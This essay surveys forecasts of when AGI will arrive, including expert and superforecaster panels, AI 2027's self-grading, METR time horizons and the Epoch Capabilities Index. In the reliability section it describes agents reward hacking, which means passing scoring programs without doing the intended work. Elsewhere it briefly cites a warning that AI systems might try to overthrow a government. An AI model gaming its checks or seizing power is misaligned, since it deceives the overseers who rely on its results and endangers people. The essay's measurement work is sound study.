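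In LEAP's 2025 results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help someone solve one. These are famous open problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with Claude of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. By November 27, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks, and the proof had passed the main ones. The institute has not yet recognized it. Panelists who had seen this proof might well give different answers about AGI, although an early success does not refute a 60% forecast for 2040.

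The results also depend on whom the organizers ask. Ezra Karger, who leads LEAP, and colleagues put the same questions about AI and the economy to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Klement summarizes the answers in *How fast is AI going to develop?* The AI specialists and the public thought rapid progress somewhat more likely than the superforecasters did. When asked to assume rapid progress, only the industry insiders expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year.

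Klement suspects that the AI experts were partly talking up their own business. They may also know more about AI, or people who expect a great deal from AI may be more likely to go into the field. The same doubt applies to AI Impacts' survey of conference authors. Economists may know how slowly firms adopt new technology but may not have followed recent models closely.

### Open platforms and trackers

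Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their answers at any time. According to TechBullion, almost 2,000 people had contributed to its AGI forecast by early 2026. The median was 2033, whereas in 2020 it was about 50 years away. People who forecast AI in their free time are probably more interested in it than most, and they read much of the same news, so having many contributors does not remove a bias that most of them share.

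No one on any of these platforms or panels has a track record on this question. Forecasters test their calibration by checking, for example, whether events they gave a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few AI forecasts have come due for such a check. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, and Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did.

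FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasters, including Kokotajlo, Cotra, Amodei, Hassabis and the Metaculus community, and compares when they expect AI to be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The tracker's author, who also appears on the chart, admits that some of their forecasts fit this definition only loosely. He leaves out most famous names because they make no precise forecasts or never update them.

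Forecasters in the tracker often move their dates in the same direction. Most moved them earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Over the following year several moved them later, including Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus community. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a forecast made it earlier again. FutureSearch notes that a careful forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Someone who expects to move a date earlier next month already has a reason to do so today. The repeated reversals suggest that forecasters react strongly to the latest models. Given these reversals, it is risky to treat the November revisions as part of a steady trend.

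### What the LEAP median means

The LEAP experts' median of 2050 holds only if AGI arrives before 2100, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave that an 80% chance. To get the overall chance by 2050, multiply the 80% by the 50% that the median stands for:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050 | before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

So the experts think it somewhat less likely than not that AGI will arrive by 2050. The other published figures convert in the same way:

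| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the chance rises evenly between those years, the overall median is 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is 40% and their overall median is also later than their conditional one.

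These results are approximate, because the product of two medians may differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 100%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 50%, 10% and 90% respectively. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 8% and 90%, with a median of 30%. Calculating the exact answer would require each panelist's pair of answers.

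### Why the dates differ

Some of the range comes from people forecasting different events. Barnett's 2035–2040 forecast for faster growth is later than Legg's 65% chance of AGI by 2028, but the two men could agree entirely about the technology, because faster growth requires businesses to put AI to work and Legg's AGI may not.

The forecasts' different conditions explain some of the remaining gap. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. LEAP's definition has no such condition, so its panelists presumably allowed for pauses, wars and bans. This cannot account for most of the gap, however. The middle of the AI Futures range for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 is 50%. Even if a slowdown were 50% likely and would rule the milestone out completely, the chance would still be 25%. The LEAP experts give AGI, the easier milestone, only about 20% by 2039.

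The remaining disagreement is mostly about AI itself. When Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI, he, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people were then doing fully remotely. *AI Timelines* gives their median forecasts as 4, 13 and 40 years. They had the same event in mind, and each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

Erdil's long forecast rests partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people, such as picking objects out of a cluttered drawer, are often hard for machines. He thinks these everyday abilities evolved over a very long time, so developers will struggle to reproduce them. He also sees slow progress in common sense and in acting independently over many steps, and he infers little about such abilities from success at mathematics and programming. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, however,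 he says he was too pessimistic about mathematics and about how quickly the leading AI companies' revenue would grow.

Alexander thinks current AI is in a sense already intelligent enough for most knowledge work, but is held back because it gets confused, makes things up and lacks initiative. He expects these faults to shrink as time horizons grow. He names recursive self-improvement as the main reason his dates might be too late. He does not know whether progress would stall for lack of computing power or become extremely fast, because nobody has seen what happens when AI researchers are plentiful and computing power is scarce. On Astral Codex Ten, he also lists reasons his dates might be too early: weak memory, a shortage of computing power around 2028, and the possibility that progress gets harder near the top of the human range, where there is less data to train on.

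The LEAP experts seem to expect AI to be able to do long tasks many years before it can do whole jobs. They predict that by 2030 AI will complete eight-hour tasks in METR's test 80% of the time, but their median date for AGI is two decades later, even assuming it arrives this century. This gap is hard to explain for people who believe that an AI able to do a day's programming will soon be able to do a month's, and then most other desk work, but not for people who think that jobs depend on judgment, memory and knowledge of a particular workplace.

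Colleagues with similar expertise disagree as well. At the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Graham Brookie considers AGI highly likely within ten years. His colleague Emerson Brooking expects progress to level off soon, because developers cannot keep adding exponentially more computing power and energy.

### Almost no dates for a takeover

Almost none of these forecasts give a date for AI taking over economic management, logistics or warfighting. Alexander comes closest for office work, because he estimates both when AI will be able to do it and when AI will actually be used for it. His median date for AGI is 2034, and his median delay between ability and use is ten years. Together these suggest that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs by roughly 2044, although medians do not add exactly. Even then, human managers might still decide how companies spend their money.

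Benaich's less famous predictions have more to do with economic management than "AGI 2027" does. etnet reports that he expects linked orders from small investors' AI agents to cause unusual swings in the stock market, and payment companies to write new rules on who is liable when an agent buys something. Both involve people letting AI spend money, which doesn't require AGI. In transport, LEAP's question about self-driving cars similarly tracks how many journeys machines are allowed to make without a driver, but not who decides where the cars go.

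The table has no forecast for warfighting. Christiano warns that AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, with drones and new weapons among their advantages, but his warning is about machines seizing power.

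## How earlier forecasts turned out

Early forecasts of human-level AI were far too optimistic. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* reports that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference told their funder that ten men working for two months could make "a significant advance" in areas such as language, self-improvement and creativity. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 no machine could hold an ordinary conversation. Slow adoption does not explain the error, because Simon's forecast, like HLMI, was about what machines would be able to do.

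Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Both experts and non-experts most often put it 15 to 25 years away, and the newer predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect this. People's judgment improves when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years for that feedback.

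Among the forecasts current in 2026, those with later dates fit this pattern best. The LEAP experts' median was 24 years away when they gave it, and the latest AI Impacts median for HLMI was 18 years away. The company leaders and the AI Futures Project expect AGI or something close to it within a few years. Their forecasts could be just as wrong as Simon's, but they can be checked sooner. Musk's runs to the end of 2026, and Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

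### Underestimates since 2022

More recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various global risks answered 172 questions. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 questions had known answers, including four about AI's results in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results on these four a 9.7% chance, and the experts had given them 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance.

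These forecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it turned out to be, so they were not cautious about technology in general. But their four errors about AI are not independent, because the same general improvement in language models led to all of them.

Todd compared forecasts with outcomes over the 18 months to October 2026, one measure at a time. The forecasts came from superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Todd suggests that when company leaders promised something within six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

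Most forecasters expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they had passed $100 billion by July. The largest error was in forecasts about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one, which mathematicians have yet to validate, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

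Todd admits that his forecasts of AI progress were too slow, although critics had accused him of believing company hype. When he joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Only his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

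He blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one because he did not know whether the speedup would last. He also misjudged how percentages grow. Suppose a score of 2% doubles every six months. After two years it is 32%, but someone who saw it rise from 2% to 4% and expected two more points every six months would predict only 10%.

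Todd's measures favor software and mathematics, where AI has improved especially fast, and some of the tests are very small. One of them, LiveCodeBench Pro, consists of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on its hardest section would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

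A reader pointed out in a comment that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. No earlier model had solved more than one, but the top four earlier models had together solved three different problems. The forecast was still much too low, but the percentages make the gain in ability look larger than it was. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, possibly on different problems, since the benchmark changes over time.

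People who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of them were fairly new to the field, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
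| SWE-Bench Verified, faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Their benchmark forecasts were close overall, with errors in both directions, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had also been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue.

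### The grading of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues made many dated, checkable predictions in *AI 2027*. In February 2026 they graded their own predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario. If something took twelve months and the scenario had it taking six, its pace was 50%.

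Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The authors calculated this figure by grouping the 15 predictions into categories and combining the results for each category. A simple average of the predictions would have given 75%, but the authors thought this gave too much weight to computing power, which was the subject of seven of them.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion AI 2027 had predicted. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%. Time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, grew 4% faster than a central path in the scenario's April 2025 model, but a third slower than its published curve, which contained an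 error.

The grade for AI's contribution to AI research was low partly because *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that it made this error because, when it published the scenario, it did not yet know of a METR trial in which programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. By late 2025, AI was helping only about as much as the scenario had assumed for early 2025.

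The authors then used the grade to adjust the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those months become:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

The authors expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

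In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the grade to 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from grading different predictions, because the project dropped its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the badly missed one for SWE-Bench Verified, and for late-2025 computing power. The largest remaining error was in predicting public attention. The project had expected many more Americans to name AI as a major problem, but the poll it relied on showed no increase. It now doubts that the poll was a good measure.

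A score of 70–90% is high for a scenario that many readers considered extreme, but it also means that events moved more slowly than Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about *AI 2027*, Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to that median.

Lifland's own median date for a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat beyond the automated coder, had been 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. In August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later, he moved his dates much earlier because of the METR report. Grading the first year or two of a scenario helps to date the rest only if the pace stays roughly the same, and the central claim of this scenario is that the pace will change.

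### How the survey medians moved

AI Impacts has asked about HLMI and the full automation of labor four times.

| Survey | HLMI | Wait | Full automation of labor | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

The expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two years. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably explains much of the shift. The expected date of full automation moved 26 years later before it moved earlier, so even when each survey is judged only against the next, the errors have not always been in the same direction.

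None of these dates has arrived, so the shift toward earlier dates shows only that researchers changed their minds. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift is more convincing because surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power all show it, though the people using each method had seen the same new products.

Some narrower forecasts from the 2016 survey are easier to check. The researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, which it did years early, and to drive trucks by 2027.

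### From test scores to firms and armies

Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores have not necessarily underestimated what it will do to the economy or to war. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but asks where the growth, job losses and changes to daily life are. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues more narrowly that time horizons give little information about reliability or about work other than software.

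In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years because they would read scans better than people. He was much closer to the truth about AI's ability to read scans than about its effect on radiologists' jobs. By his estimate, regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that faster and cheaper readings led to more scans, so hospitals did not need fewer radiologists. Hinton had also based his idea of the profession on a former student who only read scans and never talked to people.

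A similar gap appears inside AI companies. Naam reports that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because an expert who knows the code can finish a task much faster than the programmers whose times METR uses.

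Forecasters can reasonably reply that benchmarks were the best early sign they had. Developers published scores that other people could check long before anyone could measure effects on firms. Naam himself does not blame the forecasters, because companies had not yet released data on real tasks. Epoch AI suggests that its 421 forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

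Some of the available economic figures also came in higher than expected. Revenue is the clearest case, though customers can spend a great deal on AI without letting it make their decisions. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But most of them also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

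Broader predictions have a mixed record and are harder to score. The State of AI Report (2026), whose predictions Benaich grades himself, counts 33 of 69 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra revisits her January forecast that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She had thought the forecast was clearly wrong, but found the case more ambiguous when she looked more closely.

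Forecasters can't infer an earlier takeover from an early test result unless they also know what happens to the delay between them. Suppose an economist expects AI to match experts on a test of business planning in 2030, and firms to let it set their budgets 15 years later, in 2045. If AI passes the test in 2026 and the delay stays the same, firms would hand over their budgets in 2041. If the delay depends mostly on new laws, or on managers who have to retire first, the handover may still happen in 2045. A better record on benchmarks would not show whether the delay will stay the same.

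Accuracy on short-term questions has so far not shown whose long-term views to trust. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People who expect it later may agree with those who expect it sooner about the next test score but disagree about what it means, as Erdil does with the AI Futures Project. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about risks by 2100. The recent underestimates should therefore matter most to people who gave late dates because they expected slow progress on tests, and less to people who always doubted that the tests measured the right thing.

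Very few forecasts about warfare can be scored. The resolved tournament questions covered nuclear and biological weapons, but those on AI were about benchmarks and other signs of technical progress. *AI 2027* made one prediction about how a major power would respond to AI, that China would combine its AI projects into a single national effort by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project, whose members say they are not experts on China, found no sign in August that this had happened.

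## Predicting from measured trends

Many short-timeline forecasts extend a measured trend in past progress into the future. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the result depends on what the measurement covers and how long the trend lasts. Forecasters mostly extend METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

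Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can mark. One of the easiest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the hardest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Researchers estimate the length of tasks that nobody has completed.
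3. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve linking the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half for any β.

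METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. The formula then gives the model a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 22% chance of completing a 40-hour task. Its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it fails some tasks far shorter than its time horizon and completes some that are far longer.

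### The results up to 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and measured many of the models again.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
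| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | 16 hours or more | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. In August, Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The METR chart that Naam reproduced in November ends with the same model.

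METR warns on that page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the test has few tasks left that the best models fail. No task takes longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those 31. METR's David Rein stressed that the Opus 4.6 result was "extremely noisy" (quoted in Timothy Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

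METR (2026) found that small choices in its own method could move that result by hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the time horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths cut it to under eight. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed lowered it to nine hours, even though this improved the model's results. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

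### Three doubling times

The growth rate in METR's data depends on the starting year. METR gives a doubling time for the time horizon of 196 days across all models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Forecasters usually call these doubling times seven, four and three months.

The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its test, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower results for old models and higher ones for new models make growth look faster. The doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days on the original test, so the new tasks alone account for much of the apparent speedup. The three-month figure is the least certain because it covers the shortest period and the fewest models.

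### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI depends less on any one test. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combines 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard the benchmarks are and how able the models are at the same time, as an exam board does when students sit different papers. A model that gets half the answers right on a hard benchmark therefore scores higher than a model that gets half right on an easy one. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

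Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, used each to predict the following months, then added the next result and repeated the process. It measured accuracy mainly by the prediction error over six months.

Progress clearly accelerated on three of the four measures tested: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Performance made a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, then improved two to three times as fast as before.

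The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working machine learning code without outside tools, and developers had not focused on training models for these conditions. Epoch AI cautions that the other three measures lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. The test also left unclear how to extend the trend, because several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the straight lines, and curves that agree for six months can differ widely after three years.

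Epoch AI puts recent ECI growth at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam notes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The two growth rates then give:

12 months ÷ (14 ÷ 5) ≈ 4.3 months per doubling

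12 months ÷ (16.4 ÷ 5) ≈ 3.7 months per doubling

That supports the four-month rate, but it isn't independent evidence, because the rule is based on models that METR had already measured. Such conversions can also be inaccurate. Todd used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate an 80% time horizon of six hours for Mythos Preview, whereas METR's chart shows about four hours.

### Extending the trend to a year of work

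A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks of 40 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the number of doublings needed is:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7

Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the wait from March 2026. The same calculation for 80% success starts from four hours and needs about nine doublings.

| Doubling time | One-year horizon at 50% success | One-year horizon at 80% success |
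|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 7 months | Spring 2030 | Mid-2031 |

The growth rate affects the predicted dates more than the starting point does. If the true time horizon in March 2026 was eight hours instead of 16, each date in the middle column would be later by one doubling time, which is three to seven months. The dates in that column for the fastest and slowest growth rates are almost two and a half years apart.

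Growth could also speed up. Todd reports that many people expect this, because an agent that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can would have an infinite time horizon. A reader of Todd's post objected that being able to finish a task lasting several weeks does not make a junior programmer ready to lead a project lasting several years.

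An agent with a one-year horizon would have an even chance of completing a clearly specified software project that would take one skilled person a year. The steps of the project would also have to depend on one another. METR explains that 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, but repairing a complex system for 1,000 hours does if each repair reveals a new fault.

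Time horizons are measured against people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Measured against those maintainers, an agent's time horizon would be only one-fifth to one-eighteenth as long. It would need 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings to make up the difference, which would take 9 to 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

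A one-year horizon would be much weaker evidence about AI's ability to run a company. A firm with 500 employees does about a million hours of work a year, and its managers have to choose which projects deserve money and people, whereas METR gives its agents a goal and a way to tell whether they have reached it. In a military campaign, the goal may change halfway through, an enemy tries to make the plan fail, and a general who loses a brigade cannot start again.

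### Can the trend last?

Past growth required rapidly rising inputs. Developers have increased the computing power used for training roughly three- to fourfold a year. Todd estimates that the price of computing usually falls about 30% a year, so spending has to grow about 2.5-fold a year to sustain that increase. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion on training a model this year would have to spend $1 trillion within eight years. It would also need far more electricity and enough useful training data.

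Some of the recent gains may be hard to repeat. Developers have put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Raising its share of the training budget from 1% to 50% is a fiftyfold increase, but after that it can at most double unless the whole budget grows. The philosopher Toby Ord attributes much of the recent progress to models using more computing power for each answer, and he expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027.

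If the doubling time stays at four months until the end of 2026 and then returns to its earlier seven months, the one-year horizon arrives in autumn 2029. That is only a little over a year later than if the four-month rate continues.

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, more computing power will not get them there. Marcus similarly argues that many recent gains came from connecting models to conventional tools, such as programs that run and check code, so those gains do not prove that larger language models will keep improving. But an agent that depends on such tools may be just as useful to a company that wants the work done.

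People who expect the trend to continue can point to earlier warnings that proved wrong. Todd notes that Epoch AI dates the start of faster progress to early 2024, when people were saying that training on ever more text had stopped improving models. Developers found another way to improve them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR investigated at Anthropic and found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in that conclusion. AI's growing help with research could also offset a slowdown in spending.

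Twelve months is shorter than any of the waits in the table. METR has seen no sign of slowing, so it does not fit a curve that levels off, but it acknowledges that such a curve looks exponential early on. Steady growth so far is therefore good evidence about the next doubling but much weaker evidence about the seventh.

### Does a high score mean reliable work?

Marcus bases his complaint about reliability on the 50% standard, pointing out that METR's test would still be hard for the best models if it required 80% or 95% success. Using the β implied by Opus 4.5's first results, the formula puts the model's time horizon at 99% success at about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% figures because it would need many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on a few faulty tasks.

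Letting an agent retry a task helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. METR found that, on tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a reliable test picks out the successes. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed third, three attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 62%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance, three attempts would raise it to 87.5%.

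A company also needs to know which attempts succeeded. An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs and has people check them, and it removed or changed some tasks that were too easy to cheat on. A company without such reviewers could count runs that cheated as successes.

Defenders of the measurement reply that reliability has improved too. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizons. Closing a fivefold gap takes about 2.3 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, models would complete tasks at today's 50% horizon with 80% reliability in about nine months.

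Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, roughly ten times its 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Some of that gap may come from METR's choice of curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% figures of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% figures by up to 100%, which would make the gap much smaller.

Results from real work leave the matter open. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Putting these figures into METR's formula, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives a rough comparison:

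| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At these rates, agents would reach a one-year horizon on OpenAI's real tasks in late 2030 at 50% success and around 2046 at 80%. The 80% date is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the same method would give 2031. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand to agents. The 50% estimate is more robust, and it implies growth not much slower than on METR's test, but from a far lower starting point.

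Agents have similar problems with everyday office tasks. ShellBench, a test from November 2026, has agents work with emails, calendars and receipts, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but it succeeded in all three runs on less than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

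### Do software tasks represent other work?

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that many of them are unrealistic even as software work. He cites differences that METR itself has described: a computer scores the work, the agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also criticizes METR for basing task lengths on how long a small, unrepresentative group of people took.

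Automatic scoring misses some of what an employer wants. METR found that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests in a well-known benchmark. Some of the rejected changes break the project's conventions or damage other parts of the program.

Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But their success improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the test, which is the main reason to think that the trend applies beyond tidy problems. Even the messier half consisted of tasks that a computer could mark.

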